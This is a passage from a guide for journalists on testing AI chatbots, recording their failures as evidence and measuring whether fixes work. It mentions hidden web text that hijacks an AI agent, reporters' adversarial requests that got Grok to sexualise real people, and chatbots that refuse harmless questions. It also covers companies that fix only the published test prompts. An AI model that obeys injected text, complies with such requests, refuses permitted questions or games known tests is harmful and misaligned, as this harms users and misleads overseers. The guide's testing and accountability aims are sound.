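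OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Academic Researchers* is narrower still. Its eligible fields run from biology to physics and leave out the social sciences. OpenAI's *Supporting journalism from classrooms to newsrooms* describes the company's programme for newsrooms, which offers training, technical help and API credits to help journalists use AI in their own work.

In March 2026 OpenAI began paying for reports of safety problems as well as security holes (OpenAI, 2026). The scheme covers, for example, hidden text on a web page that hijacks a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may also reward reports of other flaws, case by case, if they lead directly to harm and have a specific fix. A report that a chatbot sometimes gives bad advice on liver tests might qualify on that basis, but a tester could not count on it.

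In its *Sharing & publication policy*, OpenAI welcomes research on its API, including work on bias and safety problems. But for publications about security or misuse, it reserves the right to take "appropriate actions to protect our users", without saying what these might be.

Anthropic and Google invite reports on their AI products, and Piao and colleagues counted them among the nine most supportive vendors. But Anthropic's disclosure policy, as CyberScoop quoted it in January 2026, defines good-faith research as testing "for the sole purpose" of finding a reportable vulnerability. A journalist who also wants a story does not fit that definition well, though Anthropic says it supports researchers' right to publish and asks only to coordinate the timing. Google's May 2024 terms banned adversarial prompting outside its own testing programmes. Its December 2024 generative AI policy allowed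 exceptions on educational, documentary or scientific grounds, which might help a newsroom, but Google decides whether one applies.

### When the company controls the access

Some outsiders are invited to test models with much deeper access than ordinary users have. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes how specialist groups test models before release, sometimes with the safety measures removed or the model's written reasoning visible. In exchange, the testers sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish. OpenAI says it checks for confidentiality and accuracy, and that payment never depends on the results. Several groups have published critical work under these terms, but readers can't tell what a tester left out.

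A company can also affect a study without editing the paper, by changing its product while the study is running. This happened in the best-known collaboration between academics and a technology company, which studied Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The academics took no pay from Meta and had the final say over their papers, while Meta's staff ran the experiments and handled the raw data. In one experiment, published in *Science* by Guess and colleagues (2023), some users got a chronological feed for three months, while a control group kept Facebook's usual algorithm-ranked feed. People with the chronological feed saw more material from untrustworthy sources, though their political attitudes barely changed. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook's algorithm normally protects people from misinformation.

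But Meta had made emergency changes to the ranked feed around the election to reduce false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi and colleagues (2024), in a comment in *Science*, showed that these changes reduced the misinformation that the control group saw. Suppose, for example, that the ranked feed normally shows ten unreliable posts in every thousand and the time-ordered feed shows eight. If emergency measures cut the ranked feed's figure to six, an experiment run during that period will find fewer unreliable posts in the ranked feed, even though it normally shows more.

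Meta replied that it had been open about the emergency measures. The researchers stood by their results and pointed out that they had warned that the findings might differ at another time or with another version of the algorithm. Their defence was fair, since the experiment did measure the feed people were getting that autumn. But it could not measure the feed people got the rest of the time, which most readers wanted to know about. To correct for the difference, the researchers would have needed a full record of what Meta changed and when. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, judged the research sound but called the arrangement "independence by permission" and did not recommend it as a model.

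Chatbots make this problem worse, because a company can change them in minutes. The 2024 safe harbour proposal has a related weakness. If universities test through their own API keys, the company can tell which requests come from researchers and could give them a better-behaved version than the public gets. There is no evidence that any AI company has done this, but a study that relies only on such keys could not rule it out. Comparing some of the results with those from ordinary accounts would help. Researchers generally need a law, such as the EU's Digital Services Act, to get access that a company cannot shape so easily.

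### The choices open to a newsroom

For most stories, ordinary accounts are the best place to start. Testers see what the public gets, and the company can't easily identify them. Staff have to enter each question by hand, which is slow. OpenAI also forbids account sharing, so each tester needs a separate account. A newsroom should keep its records outside the accounts in case it loses access, and should have its lawyer read the current terms before anyone poses as a teenager or tries a jailbreak.

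The paid API is better for large numbers of attempts because companies built it for automated requests. OpenAI's business terms from June 2025 still ban reverse engineering, and its usage policies apply in full. A newsroom that finds a failure through the API should also try to reproduce it by hand in the app before telling readers that the public is exposed to it.

A university partner can bring statistical skill, an ethics review and a better chance of research credits. It can't give a newsroom permission to break a company's terms of service, and working with one can be slow. OpenAI reviews applications for credits four times a year, and the credits arrive about four to six weeks after a review. The company could fix the failure in the meantime, so a partnership suits a long investigation or one that a newsroom has already begun with its own accounts.

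Joining a company's testing programme makes sense when a newsroom can't answer its question from outside, such as whether a model behaves differently with its filters removed. Before signing, the newsroom should ask for the right to publish without the company's approval and for a dated list of every change to the product during the test. If the company insists on approving publication, the newsroom should turn the offer down. If the company refuses only the list, the newsroom can go ahead but should tell readers that the product may have changed during testing.

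## Recording a failure so that others can check it

A tester with an ordinary account sees only what appears on the screen, and a screenshot is easy to fake. Any desktop browser has developer tools that let a person replace the text on a web page. This doesn't change the page on the company's server, but a screenshot of the edited version looks genuine.

Faked screenshots spread widely in May 2024, soon after Google launched AI Overviews in the United States. Some of the strangest answers were real. Google admitted in a blog post of 30 May, titled *AI Overviews*, that a summary had appeared for "How many rocks should I eat?" and had linked to a satirical article. But it also said that a "very large number" of screenshots were faked, and that the dangerous answers they showed about leaving dogs in cars, smoking while pregnant and depression "never appeared". Quartz and Android Authority both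 reported on this post, yet still described as real an answer that told a depressed person to jump off a bridge.

Google advised people who saw such screenshots to run the search themselves. This is a poor check, because the post that gave this advice also announced more than a dozen changes to the system. If a search now brings up nothing bad, the screenshot could have been fake or Google could have fixed the fault. Answers can also vary by chance. AP News' *Google makes fixes to AI-generated search summaries after outlandish answers went viral* (2024) reports that reporters asked Google twice, about a week apart, which wild mushrooms to eat, and got two different summaries, both of which a mushroom expert faulted. Outsiders have little way to check Google's claim that screenshots were fake, because it listed topics rather than individual images, and Google had an obvious interest in calling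 embarrassing answers fakes.

A share link is better evidence of what a chatbot wrote, because the company's own site displays the conversation. But the person who made a ChatGPT link can delete it or update what it shows at the same address, and deleting the conversation or the account also removes the link, according to OpenAI's *Sharing conversations and scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*. A link can also show one answer without the rest of the conversation.

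Share links also hide *custom instructions*, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Custom Instructions*. These are standing requests that users write in their settings and that ChatGPT applies to every chat. Somebody could tell ChatGPT in the settings to recommend eating rocks, ask an innocent question about diet, and share a page on which the advice appears unprompted.

### Choosing the product to test

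Before recording anything, testers need to decide exactly which product their claim covers: the app or the API, a free or a paid account, in which country, and with memory on or off. An election test in early 2024 shows what can go wrong. The AI Democracy Projects, run by the news site Proof News and a research group at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, brought together more than 40 election officials and other experts. Proof News' *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* reports that they put 26 questions a voter might ask to five models and judged 51% of the 130 answers inaccurate. GPT-4, for instance, wrongly said that Texans could wear a MAGA hat to vote.

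The testers used APIs so that they could send each question to all five models at once. Proof News' *How We Tested Leading AI Models Performance on Election Queries* lists the exact versions, such as GPT-4-0613, and acknowledges that app users might have got different answers. Meta called the results "meaningless" because the testers had used Llama 2, a model for developers, instead of the Meta AI chatbot that the public would use. Google also objected that they had not tested its consumer Gemini app.

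Meta went too far in calling the test "meaningless", because developers build public products on these APIs. Proof News pointed to two chatbot sites that used Llama 2. But Meta was right that the test showed little about Meta AI, and the headline's advice, "Don't Trust AI", applied to far more than the testers had measured.

Proof News responded to the objection a month later by asking the free consumer chatbots six of the questions. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* reports that Meta AI and Gemini gave stock replies that referred voters elsewhere and contained no errors, as the two companies had said they would. ChatGPT and Claude got the Texas hat question right this time. However, the retest found a new failure, because neither chatbot directed anyone to the voting information sites that OpenAI and Anthropic had promised to recommend.

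But it could not show how much difference the app itself made, because the API answers dated from January and the app answers from March. The models had also changed, from GPT-4 to GPT-3.5 and from Claude 2 to Claude 3 Sonnet. A better comparison puts the same question to the app and the API within the same hour, reports the two results separately, and leads with the one that concerns the public. Later testers have specified the product more exactly. States United's *AI and Elections*, for example, distinguishes between a free ChatGPT account, Google's AI in a private browser session, and Google's AI in an account with a history of browsing election-sceptic pages.

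### The capture, step by step

The closest thing to a standard for this work is the UN human rights office's *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations*, a guide for people who collect online evidence of war crimes and other abuses. For use in court, it requires at least the page's address, its source code and an image of the full page. A record of a chatbot's answer needs more, because nobody else can visit the page and get the same answer. The order below suits a test in a web browser.

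1. If a member of the public reported the failure, save that person's original conversation first, and don't add to it. The failure may depend on earlier messages or on the chatbot's memory, and a new chat may not reproduce it.
2. Synchronise the computer's clock with an internet time server and start recording the screen. Record the settings pages, including the account type, memory, custom instructions and any choice of model.
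3. Open a new chat, preferably in a new account. Type the question exactly as planned, let the answer finish, then scroll through all of it and open any links it cites.
4. Note the time in UTC, the world's reference time, so that testers in New Jersey and Arkansas can line up their results.
5. Save the full answer as text, the image of the whole page and the page's source code. A web archiving extension such as Webrecorder's ArchiveWeb.page can also save what the browser loads, even behind a login, so that others can replay the page later.
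6. Create a share link and ask somebody outside the team to open it on their own computer and save the page. Then request the account's data export, which in ChatGPT includes the custom instructions.
7. Put the same question to the API, using a dated snapshot if there is one, and save the complete request and response.
8. Save any version label, release notes and published system prompt, along with the company's terms, policies and help pages on the subject, all on the same day.

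Testers should then repeat the question as many times as the failure rate requires and keep every answer, including the good ones. They should also publish their questions so that others can repeat the test. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026), a study of chatbots' answers about US elections, includes its full sets of English and Spanish questions.

The raw API response in step 7 contains details that the app usually hides. A sample response in Anthropic's documentation includes a message number, the dated model name and the length of the question and answer in tokens. Anthropic's *Claude API errors* explains that each response also comes with a request ID, which the company's support staff can use to find the request. OpenAI also lets testers attach their own ID, which it records, according to its *API Overview*. These IDs make it hard for a company to deny having received a request,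 but only the company can look them up, and only while it keeps its logs.

Another field, the "system fingerprint", is weaker evidence. Microsoft tells developers to use it to monitor changes in the systems behind a model. But *AI model fingerprints are not unique, making them fairly useless*, a developer's post on OpenAI's forum, reports two different fingerprints in four requests to the same model. A new fingerprint therefore doesn't prove the company has changed anything that matters.

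Some of these files contain private information. A web archive can include the codes that keep a user logged in. Hakan (2025), in *The Curious Case of ChatGPT-share*, found that the source code of a ChatGPT share page contained the viewer's IP address and country. Testers should remove such details from the copy they publish and keep the original intact. A share link is also a bad way to save a vulnerable person's chat, because the chat can become public. 404 Media's *More than 130,000 Claude, Grok, ChatGPT, and Other LLM Chats Readable* reports that shared conversations ended up in a public archive. In July 2026, shared Claude chats turned up in Google searches, according to Fortune's *A trove of users' seemingly private conversations with Anthropic's Claude AI chatbot* (2026).

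### Hashes, timestamps and custody

A *hash* is a short code that a program calculates from the contents of a file. The common SHA-256 method produces one of 2²⁵⁶ possible values, and changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. If a file's hash today matches the one recorded on the day of the test, the file has not changed.

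But a hash doesn't prove that the file's contents were ever true, because a faked screenshot also has a valid hash. It doesn't prove who made the file or when, either. A tester who keeps both the file and the hash can alter the file and calculate a new hash, so somebody independent needs to hold the hash too.

A *trusted timestamp* solves this last problem. The tester sends the hash, without the file, to an independent timestamp service. The service adds the time and signs both with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the service's public key. This proves that the file existed by that time. The file could be older, because a tester can get a timestamp today for a file from last year. EU courts presume that a "qualified" timestamp, one from an officially approved provider, shows the correct date and time.

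Testers can show that a recording is no older than they say by displaying something in it that nobody could have known earlier, such as that morning's football results. This makes deception harder but not impossible, since people can edit videos. An outside witness who watches the test live is better protection.

Courts and opponents will also ask who could have tampered with the files. The *chain of custody* is a dated log of everyone who held a file and what they did with it. OHCHR recommends keeping an untouched original and doing all analysis on copies, preferably in separate storage. It also repeats IT experts' usual advice to keep at least three copies on two types of storage, with one in another place. A newsroom that blacks out a name before publication should treat the result as a new file with its own hash, because the edited file will no longer match the original. The investigative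 group Bellingcat offers a free tool called Auto Archiver that can do some of this work. It saves pages from a list of links, calculates hashes and can request timestamps.

### Archives that still work

A company can rewrite its help pages as easily as its chatbot. Windows Central's *ChatGPT chats won’t show up on Google anymore* compares two versions of an OpenAI help page. One said that shared links were "not designed" to appear in search results, and the other, from 28 April 2025, said that users could choose to let search engines list them. OpenAI's current help page on sharing gives its date only as "Updated: 16 days ago", so a saved copy can't be dated unless the tester also notes the day they saved it.

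The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine is the usual place for such copies. It was still capturing OpenAI's news pages in March 2026, as the archive address of a saved copy of OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) shows. Testers should still open each new capture to check that it contains the text. They can also list the archive's existing captures of an address, which may include a version from before the failure. *Fetching websites from the Wayback Machine* explains how to do this.

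The Wayback Machine is less reliable for the news articles that chatbots cite. Lozo (2026), in *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's*, reported that major publishers were blocking it to keep their work out of AI training. *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that hundreds of smaller outlets block it too. If an answer relies on one of these articles, the tester's own copy may be the only one available later. Public copies can also disappear. Digital Digging's *ChatGPT Confessions gone?* (2025) found 110,000 shared ChatGPT conversations in the Wayback Machine. The archive's director said it would probably honour a request from OpenAI to exclude them.

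A rival service, archive.today, is no longer a safe choice. In February 2026, English Wikipedia's editors decided to remove its almost 700,000 links to the site. They had found that archive.today's operator had altered some archived pages during a dispute with a blogger, according to *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content* (Mitchsavl, 2026). Trusting an archive's copy means trusting the people who run the archive, so it makes sense to keep a timestamped copy as well.

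### An invented example

Suppose Tarn Chat, a chatbot from the fictional company Tarn AI, tells a parent that a seven-month-old baby can eat honey. Health services advise against honey before the age of one because it can cause infant botulism, a rare but serious illness. A full record, with fictional entries, might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Tarn Chat website, free plan |
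| Account | New, opened on 18 November 2026 for this test; memory off, custom instructions empty |
| Place and device | Leeds, UK; Firefox on a Windows laptop; English |
| Session | New chat, no earlier messages |
| Question | "My baby is 7 months old. Can I put honey in her porridge?" |
| Answer | "Yes, a little honey is fine from six months." (full text in file 2) |
| Time | Question sent 14:07:32 UTC, answer complete 14:07:41 |
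| Version label | "Tarn 3" in the menu; no dated snapshot shown |
| System prompt | Not published |
| Sources cited | None |
| API comparison | 14:12 UTC, snapshot tarn-3-2026-10-02, no system prompt, default settings, request ID saved; the answer correctly advised waiting until 12 months |
| People | A. Reyes typed; B. Okafor, from another organisation, watched by video call and opened the share link at 14:15 UTC |
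| Files | 1 screen recording, 2 answer text, 3 page image, 4 page source, 5 web archive, 6 share page saved by Okafor, 7 raw API request and response, 8 account export, 9 company pages |
| Hashes | SHA-256 for every file, in two lists |
| Timestamps | 14:31 UTC for the list of files 1–7; 15:45 UTC for the list of files 8–9 |
| Company pages | Terms, health policy and release notes, saved locally and in the Wayback Machine |
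| Other attempts | 19 more in the app, 5 with the same error; all saved |
| Custody | Originals on an offline drive; copies on the newsroom's server and at its lawyer's office; log of every access |
| Removed before publication | Reyes's email address, internet address and login codes |

The first timestamp is made without waiting for the account export, which may take hours or days to arrive. One timestamp can cover several files because the list contains each file's hash.

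If Tarn AI called the answer a fake, Okafor could testify to reading it on the company's website. If the company suggested that Reyes had secretly told the chatbot to recommend honey, the recording and the account export would show that the custom instructions were empty. The company couldn't complain that the newsroom had tested only the API, or credibly accuse reporters of editing the files after it objected. It also couldn't claim that it had completely fixed the fault on 17 November.

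The timestamps alone would not rule out a forgery before 14:31. For those 24 minutes, the case depends on Okafor and on the company's logs, which Tarn AI could check but might not release. The record also doesn't show which snapshot was behind the name "Tarn 3". The API may have given the right answer because it used a different snapshot, because the app added its own instructions, or by chance. Reyes's new account might have been in a trial group, so other users may have been safer or less safe. Six bad answers in 20 attempts show that the first was not a one-off, but they don't show how many parents got the same advice.

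## Measuring a failure rate and testing whether a fix worked

A single good answer is almost no evidence that a fix worked, even though a single bad answer is enough to show that a failure is possible. In the invented Tarn Chat test, six of 20 answers about honey were dangerous. At that rate, a reporter who asked once more after Tarn AI announced a fix would have about a 70% chance of getting a safe answer even if the company had changed nothing.

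Real models' answers vary in the same way. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four small, freely downloadable models, 20 times each, at several temperatures. An AI judge sorted the answers into refusals, partial answers and full answers. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests did not get the same verdict all 20 times. Even at a temperature of zero, 5–12% of the verdicts varied, though some of that came from the judge. Requests for copyrighted text were the least stable and requests about self-harm the most stable, so no single number of repeats suits every subject.

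Larsen recommends collecting one to ten answers per request, depending on the temperature. That is enough to learn what a model usually does, but reporters are often looking for something it does rarely, which takes many more tries.

### How many tries it takes

If a product fails with probability *p* on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of *n* clean tries in a row is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

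If a product fails 5% of the time, the chance of 20 tries without a failure is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. So a tester who gets 20 good answers after an announced fix could easily be testing a product that hasn't been fixed. The tester needs 59 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure if the failure rate is still 5%.

The same formula gives the highest failure rate that is plausible after a run with no failures. Setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ to 5% and solving for *p* gives roughly 3/*n*, which is known as the rule of three. This approximation is slightly too high for short runs, so the table gives exact figures.

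| Clean tries in a row | Chance of this if the product fails 5% of the time | Chance of this if it fails 1% of the time | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 99% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 90% | 26% |
| 20 | 36% | 82% | 14% |
| 59 | 5% | 55% | 5% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 37% | 3% |
| 300 | 1 in 5 million | 5% | 1% |

The last column never reaches zero, however many tries a newsroom runs without a failure. After 300 such tries, it can report that it found no failures and that the rate is probably below 1%, but not that the failure is gone.

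When a test does find failures, the result needs a margin of error. The usual textbook formula for a 95% margin is 1.96 × √(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n*), where *p̂* is the share of bad answers. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, showed with simulated tests that this formula usually makes small samples look more certain than they are. After 20 clean tries it gives a margin of exactly zero, as though the tester had proved the product perfect. They recommend, among other methods, the Wilson interval:

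(*p̂* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p̂*(1 − *p̂*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

Free statistics software can calculate a 95% confidence interval with one line of code. For Tarn Chat's six bad answers in 20, the interval runs from 15% to 52%. A headline that gave the failure rate as 30% would imply far more precision than the test had.

How low a failure rate has to be depends on the harm and on how many people use the product. The New York Times' *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (2026) estimated that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images on X in nine days, and at least 41% of them were sexualised images of women. Users had been asking it to undress people, including children, in real photos. If a fix had cut the share to 1%, Grok would still have posted about 44,000 such images in nine days at that volume, but a tester who made 20 requests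 would most likely have seen none.

### Nine reporters test Grok

On 14 January 2026, X announced restrictions to stop Grok undressing real people (Kapoor, 2026, *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok*). Nine Reuters reporters, six men and three women in the United States and Britain, then tested the chatbot. They gave it fully clothed photos of themselves and one another and asked for sexualised or humiliating versions, telling it that the people shown had not consented. Reuters published the results on 3 February in *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*.

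The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don't consent* also gives the full counts. Between 14 and 16 January, Grok produced sexualised images in response to 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable, and in 17 they had said the images would be used to degrade the person. On 27 and 28 January, after asking xAI for comment, the reporters made 43 more requests and got sexualised images in 29 cases. ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused all the identical or nearly identical requests the reporters tried on them. When asked about its product, xAI repeatedly replied "Legacy Media Lies". Neither xAI nor X said what, if anything, had changed between the two batches.

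Grok complied with 82% of the requests in mid-January and 67% in late January, a drop of 14 percentage points. To judge whether chance could explain the drop, testers compare it with its standard error, the typical size of a chance difference between two batches this small:

√(0.82 × 0.18/55 + 0.67 × 0.33/43) ≈ 0.088, or 8.8 points

The drop is about 1.6 times the standard error (*z* ≈ 1.6). If Grok's true rate had stayed the same, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about one time in ten (*p* ≈ 0.10). Researchers usually require less than one in 20. The 95% interval for the drop is 14.4 ± 17.3 points, or about −3 to 32. The counts are therefore consistent with a large improvement, no change or a slight worsening. A method better suited to small samples gives almost the same range, from −3 to 31.

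The real uncertainty is probably wider than this calculation implies. The calculation assumes that the two batches used the same requests, but they can't have, since one had 55 and the other 43. If the late-January requests were more extreme, Grok could have refused more of them without any change to the product. The calculation also assumes that each request was independent. But in at least one conversation a reporter followed a successful request with a more extreme one, and a chatbot that has just complied may be more likely to comply again. The reporters would have needed about 140 independent requests in each batch to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop of this size.

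Reuters handled this well by publishing both counts and saying it could not tell whether the lower rate came from changes to the model or policy, or from randomness. xAI's internal records, which the European Commission had ordered X to keep, might settle the question.

The late-January batch is more informative on its own than in the comparison. In March, lawyers for X and xAI wrote that "stringent technical safeguards" against images of real people in revealing clothes had been in place worldwide since at least 20 January. A week after that date, Grok still complied with 29 of the reporters' 43 requests (Wilson interval 53% to 80%). If the safeguards covered the version of Grok that the reporters used, they were failing on most requests of this kind. The reporters designed their requests to probe for the fault, so the rate applies only to similar requests and is little evidence of how often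 Grok complied with users in general.

The lawyers' letter was part of a Dutch lawsuit brought by Offlimits, a foundation that fights online sexual abuse, to stop Grok from generating sexually abusive images. The companies "categorically" rejected any suggestion that Grok still allowed them. On 9 March, Offlimits used Grok to turn a photo of a real man into an undressing video. Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) found that this video raised reasonable doubt about the companies' denial. The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits's prompts and Grok on X had refused them, but the judge called this "insufficient" and granted the ban.

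The statistics support the judge on both points. A single counterexample disproves a claim that something can't happen. A refusal when the request is repeated shows little, because a product that complied two times out of three would still refuse a third of the time. The companies had also conceded in court that nobody could guarantee 100% compliance. Their position would have been easier to defend if they had claimed that such images were now rare and published a failure rate, since one video would have done little to disprove that.

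In June, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) covered an investigation that found such images still on the platform. Testers need to say whether they measured hosting or generation, because a company can stop its chatbot from making new deepfakes and still leave thousands of old ones online.

### Choosing the questions for a retest

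A retest should repeat the original test with the same kind of account and the same settings. If the baseline came from the API, the retest should not use the app. Testers should also set the number of tries in advance, because someone who keeps asking until a bad answer appears, or stops as soon as the results look clean, will bias the result toward the one they wanted.

The core of the retest should be every prompt from the original test, repeated word for word, including those that got good answers. Suppose a newsroom asks 100 questions once each, and the product has a 20% chance of failing on any of them. About 20 will fail. If the newsroom later retests only those 20, about four will fail again, and the product will seem to have improved by 80% even though it hasn't changed. Retesting a collection of readers' screenshots produces the same error, because people send in only the failures,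 so the first measurement has to come from fresh attempts at those prompts.

Using the same prompts also lets testers compare results question by question. Suppose a chatbot gives 40 bad answers to 100 questions before a change and 28 afterwards. Treated as two separate batches, these totals are inconclusive (*p* ≈ 0.07). But suppose 16 questions went from a bad answer to a good one, four went the other way and 80 stayed the same. If the change had no real effect, each of the 20 switches would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as 16 to four would occur only about 1% of the time. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends a version of this method, McNemar's test, for small yes-or-no comparisons. Arawjo's free software, evalstats, runs it automatically but reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items.

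After GPT-5 came out in August 2025, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, gave GPT-5 and GPT-4o the same 120 prompts on subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. GPT-4o gave 52 harmful answers and GPT-5 gave 63. Futurism presented this as a clear-cut downgrade, but a gap of that size between two separate batches would arise by chance about 15% of the time. Comparing the two models' answers to each prompt could make the case stronger or weaker. OpenAI objected that the group had tested the API rather than ChatGPT, and before improvements made in October.

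Repeating the fixed set shows only how the product handles those exact prompts. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed list of questions from performance on the wider range of similar questions. The public mostly cares about the wider range, because parents don't all phrase a question about honey in the same way. To measure it, testers need variants of each question, such as versions with spelling mistakes, in another language or with the key fact mentioned in passing. If the budget allows 200 tries, asking 100 questions twice each will usually reveal more about the wider range than asking ten questions 20 times each.

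A newsroom should keep some of its test prompts secret. Once it has published prompts or sent them to the company, the company can fix only those, either deliberately or because its engineers start with the examples they have. NIST keeps its test data from developers for a related reason. It wants to stop test questions from leaking into training data and inflating scores, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

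An outside tester can't keep questions completely secret, because every prompt passes through the company's servers and may stay in its logs. A partial solution is to write a large pool of held-back questions and split it at random before the original test. Testers use one half for the first measurement and save the other for the retest. Because the split is random, the halves should be about equally hard. But testers can't compare the results question by question, so this part of the test needs more questions.

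### Checking for damage

A company can get a perfect score on dangerous questions by refusing to answer anything on the subject. This is *overblocking*, and testers can find it with harmless questions that resemble the dangerous ones. For Tarn Chat, they might ask whether an adult with a cough can eat honey, or what a parent can put in a baby's porridge instead of honey. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) uses XSTest, a ready-made set for more general tests, which has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones.

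When a company loosens a filter that refused too much, it also matters whether the model still refuses the requests it should. *RefusalBench* (2026) tests how models handle questions about biology. It includes 15 requests that a well-behaved model should almost always refuse, each put to 19 models five times. If a model started answering such requests after an update, its lower refusal rate elsewhere would not be an improvement.

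A retest also needs control questions unrelated to the failure, such as how to treat a sprained ankle. If Tarn Chat's scores on the honey questions improve while its control scores stay the same, the company has probably changed something specific to the subject. If the control scores change just as much, the company may have switched to a new model, or the scorers may have become more lenient.

### Scoring the answers

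The scorers need a written rule that covers awkward cases and that they apply the same way both times. In 24 of the 98 requests to Grok, the reporters did not get the sexualised image they asked for, but Grok described only seven of those 24 requests as inappropriate. In other cases it gave no response, sent a generic error message or produced images of different people. Scorers who count error messages as refusals can mistake a busy server for a fix. *RefusalBench* counts empty and filtered responses as refusals, which makes sense when measuring whether the user got dangerous information. In a retest it is safer to count them separately.

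Scorers also shouldn't know which answers came from before the fix, since someone who expects an improvement may see one that isn't there. The simplest way to hide this is to remove the dates and version names, shuffle the old and new answers together, and score them all again. This works only if the testers kept every answer from the first round. Two people should score each answer independently, and the report should include how often they disagreed.

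*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) reports a test of four models on 726 adversarial prompts, repeated later on their successors. Raters judged how harmful each answer was without knowing which model had written it. Harmful answers became more common between GPT-4o and GPT-5 and between Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5, and somewhat less common in models from Mistral and Alibaba. The size of the increases is unclear. The paper gives an overall rise of 8% for the GPT models, but its separate results for prompts with and without images imply a rise of about 20 points.

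Seventeen people rated the earlier models' answers and 12 rated the later ones, so differences in strictness might account for part of the change. They can't easily account for all of it, because the ratings moved in opposite directions for different companies, and the researchers' statistical model allowed for strict and lenient raters. Ford and colleagues also had the raters mark outright refusals. The newer GPT and Claude models refused less often than the old ones. A refusal counts as harmless on the scale, so some of the older models' good scores came from not answering.

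Many testers now use an AI model to score answers, which makes hundreds of tries affordable. But AI judges have biases, such as favoring longer or more confident answers. If an update makes a chatbot wordier, the judge may give it higher scores even though human readers would see no improvement. Arawjo found that judges can produce false findings even when they agree closely with human scorers. For yes-or-no scores, closer agreement reduced this risk but did not remove it. He recommends that people score a random sample of at least 15 answers, preferably more, and that testers use the judge's errors on that sample to correct the full result. A newsroom with 200 short answers about honey would find it easier to have two people read them all.

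### Telling a narrow fix from a broad one

The table below shows what Tarn Chat's results might look like after three kinds of fix. The figures are invented, and each row covers 60 answers.

| Questions and what the testers count | Before | After a narrow fix | After overblocking | After a broad fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published questions: dangerous answers | 18 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Reworded variants: dangerous answers | 17 | 16 | 0 | 1 |
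| Held-back questions: dangerous answers | 19 | 18 | 1 | 2 |
| Harmless questions about honey or baby food: refusals | 1 | 1 | 44 | 2 |
| Unrelated health questions: wrong answers | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

After a narrow fix, the exact prompts pass but variants still fail, as reworded searches about liver tests reportedly did at first in Google's AI Overviews. A tester who repeated only the published questions would have concluded that the fault was fixed. Overblocking removes the dangerous answers but also most of the useful ones. It may be a reasonable emergency measure, and it is safer for babies than the original fault, but parents who can't get an answer about porridge may turn to a worse source.

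The broad fix still leaves four dangerous answers in 180, about 2%, down from 30%. The Wilson interval runs from roughly 1% to 6%, and would be wider if several of the answers came from the same question. Tarn AI could fairly say it had made the failure much rarer, but not that it had eliminated it. No one could tell from these figures how the company did it, because retraining the model and adding a well-designed filter could give the same results.

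## Asking the company for comment, and publishing in time

A newsroom that has measured a failure should put its findings to the company before publishing them. The company may spot a mistake in the method or know of an explanation that outsiders can't see. In England, when a publisher defends a libel claim on public-interest grounds, courts also consider whether it asked for comment. But the company also learns from the request what to change. When the Guardian wrote about Google's summaries on liver tests, Google apparently blocked the newspaper's exact phrases first.

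Something similar happened in August 2025, when Reuters asked Meta about an internal document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* reports that the document set rules for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, and that Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved it. The rules allowed chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual" and to generate false medical information. Meta confirmed that the document was genuine. According to Global News, which carried the story, Meta said that after getting Reuters's questions it had removed the passages that allowed flirting and romantic roleplay with children.

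The removal did not weaken the story, because Reuters already had the document when it asked for comment, and it got Meta to confirm both the old rule and the change. But the document showed only what Meta permitted, not how often its chatbots behaved that way, and deleting a passage from it didn't necessarily change the chatbots. Meta went further after publication, announcing "interim changes" that limited teenagers to chatbots focused on education and creativity, and a spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). The day after the story, Senator Josh Hawley told Meta to preserve its records so that Congress could investigate (Hawley (2025), in *Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*).

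### A working order

Reporters who have only a chatbot's answers, and no leaked document, need to be more careful about the order of their steps. Each step below has a drawback.

1. Finish the first round of tests and get a trusted timestamp for the files before contacting the company. Users remain exposed in the meantime, so tests of a dangerous fault should take hours, not weeks.
2. Send the company a random sample of the prompts with the full answers, the totals for the whole test and the scoring rule. If it gets every prompt, it can fix only those. If it gets none, it can't check anything.
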